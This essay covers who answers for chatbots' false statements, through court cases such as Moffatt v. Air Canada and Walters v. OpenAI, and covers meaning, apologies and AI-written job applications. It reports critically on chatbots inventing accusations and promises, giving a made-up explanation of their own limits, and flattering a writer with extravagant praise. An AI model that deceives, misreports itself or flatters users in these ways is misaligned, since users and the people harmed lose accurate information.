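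Companies that sell chatbots don't bear all the harm the chatbots cause. If a chatbot gives a tenant false advice about a deposit, the tenant may lose the money without ever finding out why. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti argues that the filing describes risks only as possible costs to the company, and proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else. This statement would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

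## Who is held responsible for a chatbot's false statements?

A tenant who loses a deposit after following a chatbot's advice might blame the company that made the chatbot, or regret not checking the answer. The tenant might also blame the chatbot, which can't repay the money. Hicks, Humphries and Slater worry about this in Scientific American, where they argue that attributing agency to the programs may shift blame away from programmers and users. But people who blame the chatbot more won't necessarily blame the humans less, because blame isn't a fixed amount to share out. Parents who are angry with a child for breaking a window may be just as angry with the babysitter.

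Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies the claim to laws and public contracts. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to score applications and refuses every applicant who scores below 60. Somebody chose the threshold and somebody chose to act on the score, but "the AI refused the claim" mentions neither choice. Brookings wants legislators to use "decide" only for people and institutions, and to name the contractor that runs the face-matching software instead of writing that "AI verifies identity". The article cites research on trust in human-like systems, but none on whether wording changes whom people blame. It also acknowledges that many US state laws already name who must test and monitor a system.

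### Companies and their own chatbots

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a refund.

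British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". In his words, not the airline's, it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The argument would also have excused Air Canada for what its human staff said, so it probably had little to do with how human the chatbot seemed.

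Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Air Canada gave no information about how it worked and Moffatt used it shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Rivers thought it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

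In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against a cosmetic clinic in a similar case. The clinic's chatbot had given the two managing directors specialist titles they did not hold, such as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery" (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The clinic could not avoid liability by calling the chatbot a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The judgment is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

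Google tried a different defence when two publishing companies sued it in Munich over an AI Overview, the summary it puts with its search results. In January 2026, people who searched for a publishing business together with the German word for "scam" saw an Overview that accused the business of luring customers into subscription traps. Google's own autocomplete suggested the search. Google argued, without blaming its AI, that it was only displaying other people's information, so the statements were not its own, and that it had to act only once someone had shown it an obvious violation. Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled mostly in the companies' favour on 28 May.

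The court rejected this partly because the overview contained claims that appeared in none of its sources. The publishers would have had nobody to sue over those claims if Google was not responsible, which PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* lists among the court's main reasons. The court also distinguished overviews from ordinary search results. Earlier judges had not given search engines a general duty to check the pages they list, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. But people can find their way around the internet without a summary, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats the claims, though it said it would appeal.

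Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for a search engine, rejecting trademark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search results because users understand such text as a summary of other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The two courts applied different areas of law, so their decisions don't strictly conflict. Neither court attributed the words to the AI, but they disagreed about whether the words belonged to the search company or to its sources.

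### When nobody pays

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT invented a claim that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the organisation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes much of the order, which gives three separate grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

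The vocabulary that worries Hicks, Humphries and Slater appeared in court in Walters's case against OpenAI. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) has a heading with the words "ChatGPT Had Made a Mistake". But the judge did not excuse OpenAI by blaming ChatGPT. She asked what a reasonable publisher would have done, and held that a publisher is not negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake", which attributes the mistake to the publisher rather than the program. Walters lost on this point because he offered no evidence of what more OpenAI should have done, while OpenAI's expert testified, unchallenged, that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry.

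OpenAI's other argument was much closer to the Glasgow paper. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company suggested that ChatGPT's outputs can never really count as fact because they are "probabilistic". Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, and a defence lawyer could quote them. If everything a chatbot produces is bullshit and readers know it, its false accusations shouldn't damage anyone's reputation. They could answer that a company that builds a bullshit machine is responsible for what it produces. That may be right morally, but the first ground in Walters' case concerned what the reader could reasonably believe, and calling the output bullshit helps the company on that question.

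A Chinese case also shows that denying a chatbot agency can help its maker. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. When he produced evidence of the error, the chatbot generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong and a suggestion that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for nearly 10,000 yuan, Sixth Tone reports. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that an AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as anyone's agent, so the promise did not express the company's intention, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*. The court also required proof of fault before it would hold the developer liable for the false information. Liang would have had a better case if the court had treated the chatbot as the company's representative.

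Few American claims have progressed further than Walters'. In August 2025, Meta settled a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the attack on the US Capitol, so the case left no ruling for later courts to follow.

### Warnings and invitations to trust

The judges disagreed about how much readers should have checked for themselves.

| Case | What might have alerted the reader | Did it help the company? |
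|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | A link to a page with the correct rule | No |
| Walters v. OpenAI | General disclaimers, warnings in the conversation, the reader's own experience | Yes |
| Publishers v. Google (Munich) | Links to sources, a general awareness that AI can be wrong | No |

Riehl had unusually good reasons to doubt ChatGPT. It had told him that it could not open the link he provided and had no information about the period of the lawsuit. He knew from experience that it sometimes made things up, and within 90 minutes he confirmed that it had done so again. Rivers, by contrast, saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of an airline's website was accurate and another was not. In Munich, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI information blindly. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judges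 rejected this argument because the overview read as a complete statement and gave no sign of being unreliable.

Goldman points out that if general disclaimers were enough to defeat a defamation claim, there would be nothing left to litigate. The order in Walters' case doesn't establish that they are enough, because the judge also relied on what Riehl knew and on warnings specific to his question. A general disclaimer is a poor substitute for that knowledge and those warnings, and someone a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud may never see it.

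The argument that no reasonable person would believe a chatbot also fits badly with the way companies sell chatbots. OpenAI's terms tell users not to rely on output as a "sole source of truth", as AEI notes, while its chief executive has compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert. A company can consistently say that its product is very good and sometimes wrong, as a medical laboratory might. But it can't easily advertise answers that people will act on and then argue in court that no reasonable person would have believed one. The argument gets weaker as chatbots improve, because it is reasonable to believe a source that is nearly always right. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, similarly thinks that as people come to treat AI output as authoritative, courts may find it harder to assume that a reasonable user would not take it as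 fact.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

When a lawyer relies on a chatbot, courts hold the lawyer responsible. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mention the best-known example, Mata v. Avianca, in which a New York court imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court", as quoted by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The finding of bad faith concerned what the lawyers had avoided finding out and had told the court, rather than their carelessness in trusting ChatGPT.

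Later courts have also treated lawyers more harshly for evading responsibility. A Colorado lawyer served a 90-day suspension after discovering invented cases before a hearing, keeping quiet about them, and then falsely blaming a legal intern. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. In an Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them. The court called this a cover-up, and penalties and fees came to $110,204.38, far above the $3,000 median for US cases involving lawyers with a recorded sum.

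Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has counted such cases since April 2025. His database had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It includes court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on invented material, usually fake citations. Many of these cases ended with only a warning. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom alone.

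The numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the database can't show how often they are caught relying on its false statements. But over a longer period, cases involving US lawyers have increased. Vaquill's count rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 by mid-October 2026.

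The database doesn't name the tool in nearly four fifths of those lawyers' cases. This counts against the idea that courts blame the chatbot, since they often don't establish which one was used. But it doesn't put pressure on the manufacturer either. A judge who only needs to know whether the lawyer checked the citations has no reason to ask whether the manufacturer did enough to prevent false ones. The manufacturer may therefore escape attention because the lawyer's duty is so clear, even if nobody mistakes the software for a person.

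That duty is harsher on people who have no lawyer. They account for 885 of the 1,492 US cases in Vaquill's count, or 59%. In a passage quoted by Willison, Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford Law School, called it a scandal that AI tools had "betrayed" so many of them. "Betrayed" describes software as if it were a person and moves blame away from users, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater list as a danger. The word seems fair here, because people who can't afford a lawyer are poorly placed to recognise a fake precedent, and it draws attention to the products that supplied it.

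### Blame outside the courts

The effect that worries the Glasgow authors is unlikely to show up in court, because the law settles in advance who can be a defendant, and judges are practised at tracing harm back to a person or company with a duty of care. None of these courts held a chatbot responsible. This is reassuring about legal liability, but we can infer little from it about the much larger number of people who lose money or time and never sue.

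Experiments give only weak evidence that the way a chatbot is described changes whom the public blames. The students in Petersen and Almor's study blamed the company more than "Dr. A.I." whichever description they had read, and only those with little experience of AI showed signs of a shift. Hou and colleagues found no substantial effect of human-like wording. Both studies asked for opinions about other people's misfortunes, but someone who has followed bad advice must also decide whether to complain to the company, ask for a refund or let the matter drop. An experiment could give people a small loss caused by a chatbot's false answer, describe the fault to some as a hallucination and to others as a defect in the company's product, and count how many in each group ask for a refund.

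## What would it mean for chatbot text to devalue meaning?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater turned Frankfurt's warning about squandering respect for truth into one about squandering meaning, but "meaning" has several senses. A sentence has a meaning in English. A speaker can mean what a sentence says, and so be answerable for it. A letter of thanks can mean a great deal to someone who already knows every fact in it, because the writer took the trouble to write. Chatbots might damage any of these, but the damage supports their argument only if it comes from people treating chatbots as concerned with truth. If it comes just from the amount of text machines now produce, changing how people talk about chatbots won't prevent it.

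### Do chatbots' sentences mean anything?

Hicks and colleagues accept that chatbot text is usually meaningful, but Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that it is literally meaningless according to nearly every major theory of how words get their meaning. Some theories require a speaker who intends to communicate. Others require a speaker who follows conventions, which on one account means being able to do otherwise. People who drive on the left could drive on the right, for example, but a heart has no alternative to pumping blood. A third group requires the right causal or social connection between a speaker's words and the things they refer to.

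Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory explains this as make-believe. People say that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, and although nobody thinks Italy is a boot, imagining one helps them find the town. Similarly, users imagine that a chatbot is a speaker in order to learn about the world. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He took this as a sign of how easily the program could produce delusions, but Mallory thinks she wasn't deluded. It would be irrational to believe that a program both is and isn't an intelligent being, but anyone can imagine that it is one while believing that it isn't.

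If Mallory is right, people can treat a chatbot as a truthful speaker without believing it is one, just as they can watch an actor play Caesar without believing he is Caesar. But a user who is told that the capital of Burkina Faso is Ouagadougou only pretends that someone is speaking, and really believes the claim about the capital. So a user who knows that nobody is speaking can still accept a false answer.

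Stone and Stojnić see no need for make-believe, because they think the usual theories are wrong about people too. They imagine a doctor who accidentally texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", a message meant for the doctor's child. The nurse carries out a test at four and can fairly claim to have followed instructions, although the doctor never intended to give any. A quiz contestant who says "rats" after intending to say "cats" has given a meaningful but wrong answer. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the conventions of a language determine what a sentence means, whatever the speaker has in mind. To produce meaningful sentences, a chatbot only has to select English words and combine them according to those conventions. They compare it to a chess program, whose moves are moves in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

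A defender of the usual theories could reply that the doctor and the contestant did intend to say something, so their slips are a poor guide to text that nobody intended. Stone and Stojnić have another argument that is harder to answer. When ChatGPT told Amanda Guinzburg that it had read her essays, critics called the claim false, and a meaningless string of words can't be false. Mallory could say that it was false within the make-believe, as it is false that Sherlock Holmes lived in Paris. But critics would still have to interpret the sentence in the ordinary way before they could object to it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to interpret chatbot text this way too, since text with no content couldn't mislead anyone about the facts.

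The philosopher David Gunkel takes the more radical position that meaning never depended on a speaker's intention. If so, chatbots can't have broken a connection between the two. Stone and Stojnić are more moderate, because they accept that people usually have something in mind when they speak and usually succeed in communicating it.

Chatbot text may lack a speaker who means it, but none of these views implies that chatbots take meaning away from other sentences. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will mean the same thing after chatbots have produced it a million times, whether or not readers think chatbots care about truth.

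### Apologies that nobody makes

An assertion gives people information and makes the speaker answerable for it. Apologies are a good test of what happens when the speaker isn't answerable, because an apology often tells the other person nothing new. In *Chatbot apologies*, the philosophers P.D. Magnus, Alessandra Buccella and Jason D'Cruz describe a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its wrong answers had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this could be, and that it wanted to "help make things right". From a person, this would come close to an offer of compensation, but Copilot's only concrete offer was to look into the topic again.

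Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz compare chatbots' apologies with twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith lists for the most serious kind of apology. For example, the person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to do so, feels sorrow, and commits to reform and redress. A bank's recorded apology to callers on hold has only a few of the twelve, since it does little more than admit the delay and reach the person affected. They think a chatbot's apology is wordier than the bank's but no better.

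They also argue that a chatbot can't apologise at all. An apology is an act, like an umpire's call, that only someone in the right position can perform. It also requires beliefs about oneself. A chatbot writes "I apologize" because its training text contains many first-person sentences, but reproducing them doesn't give it the belief that it has done wrong.

They think Mallory's make-believe doesn't help here. Imagining that Orion is a hunter helps people find a star, and imagining that a chatbot is a speaker helps them learn the capital of Burkina Faso. Both pretences lead to something real, but imagining that Copilot is sorry leads only to further imaginings about Copilot.

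But a company can still take responsibility for its chatbot's words. If Microsoft had issued the $130 refund, Copilot's reply could have served as the company's apology, much as a letter from a customer service department does. The user would then have had someone to complain to if the money didn't arrive.

Users don't seem to expect much more than information from a chatbot's apology. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Zahra Ashktorab of IBM Research and colleagues, including the same three philosophers, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made an error and a user called Alice pointed it out. Participants chose between pairs of apologies. One kind just said "I'm sorry", one explained the cause of the error, and one sympathised with Alice. The same correction followed each apology.

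Overall, participants preferred explanations to sympathy, and sympathy to a bare apology, but they preferred sympathy when the chatbot had given Alice stereotyped career advice. When it had invented a reference, no kind of apology was significantly more popular than another. Fewer than 8% of those who chose an explanation mentioned accountability. About half said they appreciated learning what had gone wrong, which a chatbot can explain without having any moral standing.

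The explanation may be unreliable too. In another conversation that Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz describe, a user asked a chatbot based on Meta's Llama why it could not provide links to its sources. The chatbot suggested that links might violate copyright. When the user objected, it withdrew the suggestion, said it had no insight into the reasons, and apologised again. In the experiment's script, Alice catches the chatbot inventing a reference, then thanks it for a replacement without looking it up first.

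The experiment doesn't show whether chatbots' apologies make people value each other's apologies less. Testing that would require measuring how people respond to a friend's apology after weeks of receiving apologies from chatbots. There is some reason to doubt the effect, since companies have long played recorded apologies to callers and people still care whether a friend is sorry.

How people treat chatbots does matter to this kind of harm. Someone who takes an answer as another person's word may assume that somebody has checked it and will correct it if it is wrong. That is a mistake about who is responsible for the answer, and people can make it without thinking that the chatbot cares about truth. Passengers hold a railway company responsible for its departure boards, and some courts have held companies responsible for their chatbots. A notice that nobody at the company has checked an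 answer would correct this mistake more directly than a new word for "hallucination".

### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

Some researchers want the law to make companies answerable for more of what their chatbots produce. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output that contains small inaccuracies, misleading references or bias. They consider it a new type of harm with long-term, cumulative risks. A chatbot that gives the wrong month for the opening of a bridge harms hardly anyone, but if thousands of pupils copy the date into their homework and some of it ends up online, the correct date becomes harder to find. In an abstract for the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*, Wachter warns that such subtle errors could gradually degrade and homogenise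 knowledge.

Wachter and her co-authors looked for duties to tell the truth in European human rights law, the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act, and its directives on liability for products and AI. They found that existing duties often don't apply to private companies. The duties also cover people or platforms, and a chatbot is neither, according to Scimex's *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*. They propose a legal duty for companies that provide language models to minimise careless speech. The Oxford Internet Institute explains that companies would have to be open about their training data, their models' limitations and how they fine-tune the models, and build fact-checking and confidence scores into the output.

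The duty falls on the company, which can take care, although the word "careless" could suggest that the chatbot should have taken more. The duty would cover even errors that nobody would sue over, such as a wrong date for the bridge, because it doesn't depend on finding a victim. It would be harder to apply to disputed questions, where somebody has to decide what counts as true. Wachter and colleagues propose involving the public in that decision instead of letting companies make it privately, which might work for general standards but hardly for millions of individual answers.

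Careless speech is harmful partly because there is so much of it. A pupil who thinks of a chatbot as a mindless tool may copy the wrong month just as readily as one who thinks it is trying to be accurate. Errors damage knowledge only if people believe them, so excessive trust can make the harm worse. But people may trust the chatbot because it is usually accurate, in which case describing it in less human terms would make little difference.

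### When writing stops being evidence

An apology in a handwritten letter is more convincing than the same words in a text message, because the letter takes more effort. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) calls such a letter a mental proof, meaning an observable action that certifies something others can't observe, such as a person's values, intentions or knowledge. Mental proofs matter most where people can't easily enforce honesty, for instance in hiring and dating. If a chatbot can write the letter in seconds, the same words are weaker evidence that the sender is sorry.

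Job applications provide the best evidence that this has happened. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short tasks. They had a language model score applications from 0 to 18, giving most weight to how closely each one addressed the particular job. Applications that workers had copied almost word for word from their earlier ones got no credit for addressing the job.

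Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $25.67 less, on jobs where workers typically asked for between $30 and $250. For applications after March 2024, a one-standard-deviation increase was worth only $14.85. The estimates imply a larger proportional fall per point, from about $9.20 to $3.30, because scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points.

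Employers had been rewarding more than good prose. Workers spent less than two minutes on an average application, but those who spent longer wrote more closely tailored ones and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job. A tailored application was therefore evidence of effort, which was in turn evidence of ability. But among applications written with the website's own AI tool, the better tailored ones tended to take less effort.

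Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before ChatGPT, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total benefits to workers and employers fell by only 1%. The simulation describes an extreme case, since employers still placed some value on tailored applications in 2024.

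Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications in two fields on the same website, which introduced its AI tool in April 2023. They measured how closely the wording of each cover letter matched the job post. After the launch, the correlation between this match and whether the employer contacted the applicant fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers had written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which applicants had used the tool, so people who still wrote their own letters lost some of the advantage of doing so.

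Employers instead gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22%. This may make it harder for newcomers to find work. It may not help employers much either because, by Galdin and Silbert's estimate, workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. But Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages in the five months after the launch. Most workers in their study submitted the tool's draft with little or no editing, but the same worker was more likely to receive an offer after spending longer on editing.

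Experiments with personal messages measure the loss of evidence more directly. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked 119 people to imagine receiving a message from a friend called John. Some messages carried a label stating that AI had helped to write parts of them. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to communicate in this way. The researchers calculated

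score = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means a message is no evidence either way. John's apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so on average the label removed all of the apology's value as evidence that John was a warm person.

In a second study, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7 after reading one of four kinds of message.

| John's message | Warmth without label | Warmth with AI label |
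|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boasting | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. If people simply disliked the use of AI, the label should have lowered all four ratings. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence about the sender. Participants mostly thought that John had needed help finding the right words, and few took his use of AI as a sign of bad character.

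Real messages seldom carry such labels. In November 2024, Zhu and Molnar showed 647 Americans an email from someone called Alex, such as a letter of thanks or a job application (*Blissful (A)Ignorance*, 2025). ChatGPT had written all the emails, but the researchers gave participants different information about them. They then combined ratings of qualities such as sincerity and intelligence into one score, with 0 as the average across the whole experiment.

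| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| Nothing about its origin | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI wrote it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

People who knew nothing about the email's origin judged Alex as if Alex had written it. Those who knew that either was possible were more critical. If p is the probability they gave to AI having written it, and they weighed the two possibilities accordingly, then

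0.13 = (1 − p) × 0.39 + p × (−0.94)

which makes p about 0.2. Zhu and Molnar consider these impressions too favourable, since 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But participants had done so on an average of only 2.25 days out of 14, so one in five may have been a reasonable guess about any particular email. The clearer failure was that people didn't consider the possibility at all unless someone mentioned it. They may be warier two years later.

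Employers on Freelancer.com noticed the change much sooner, perhaps because they were spending their own money and had about 50 applications to compare for each job. The effect was larger among employers who had recently hired in the same field. So chatbots have already made some writing less valuable as evidence, though people may still credit those who write to them privately with effort they didn't make.

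This does devalue meaning, but it gives little support to the Glasgow argument. The employers didn't need to believe that a chatbot cares about truth. They discounted tailored letters because the letters had become easy to produce, and that would still be so if everyone called chatbots bullshit machines. More suspicion could even hurt people who write for themselves. Alex made a worse impression when readers knew only that AI might have written the email, and if Alex had written every word, there would have been no easy way to prove it.

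### Could accurate answers strengthen regard for truth?

Chatbots might also have the opposite effect to the one Hicks, Humphries and Slater fear. When a family has a thermometer at home, it is easier to measure a child's temperature than to guess whether the child has a fever. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments and thinks it may sometimes be more rational to trust their output than another person's word. If asking a chatbot is easier than searching a library, people may check claims they would once have let pass.

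The journalist Ezra Klein, whom Stone and Stojnić quote, needed a camp for his children on two days when the usual ones were closed. GPT-5 found almost a dozen, all of them real, and his children are enrolled in one. He could check each answer by contacting the camp, and checking was worthwhile because the answers were good. Experiments by Costello and colleagues also offer some support, since a language model that argued against a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it.

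These examples show that accurate answers can leave people better informed, but people can be better informed without caring more about truth. Someone whose chatbot is nearly always right may stop asking where its answers come from. To test the reply, researchers could spend several months following people who use a chatbot with reliable, checkable sources, and record whether they check claims from elsewhere, such as a politician's speech, more often than before.

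Stone and Stojnić would welcome more truthful chatbots but don't think truth is enough. They think that even if a system could read like an editor and really did find Guinzburg's essays stunning, its extravagant praise would still be manipulative, because it would lead her to overestimate the system and use it compulsively. They recall that Weizenbaum, following the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, thought public life depends on people giving reasons and listening to one another as equals, and doubted that AI could ever contribute to this.

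ChatGPT also offered to write Guinzburg's letter to the literary agent, though she hadn't asked it to. Such a letter could describe her essays accurately, but it wouldn't show the agent how she writes.
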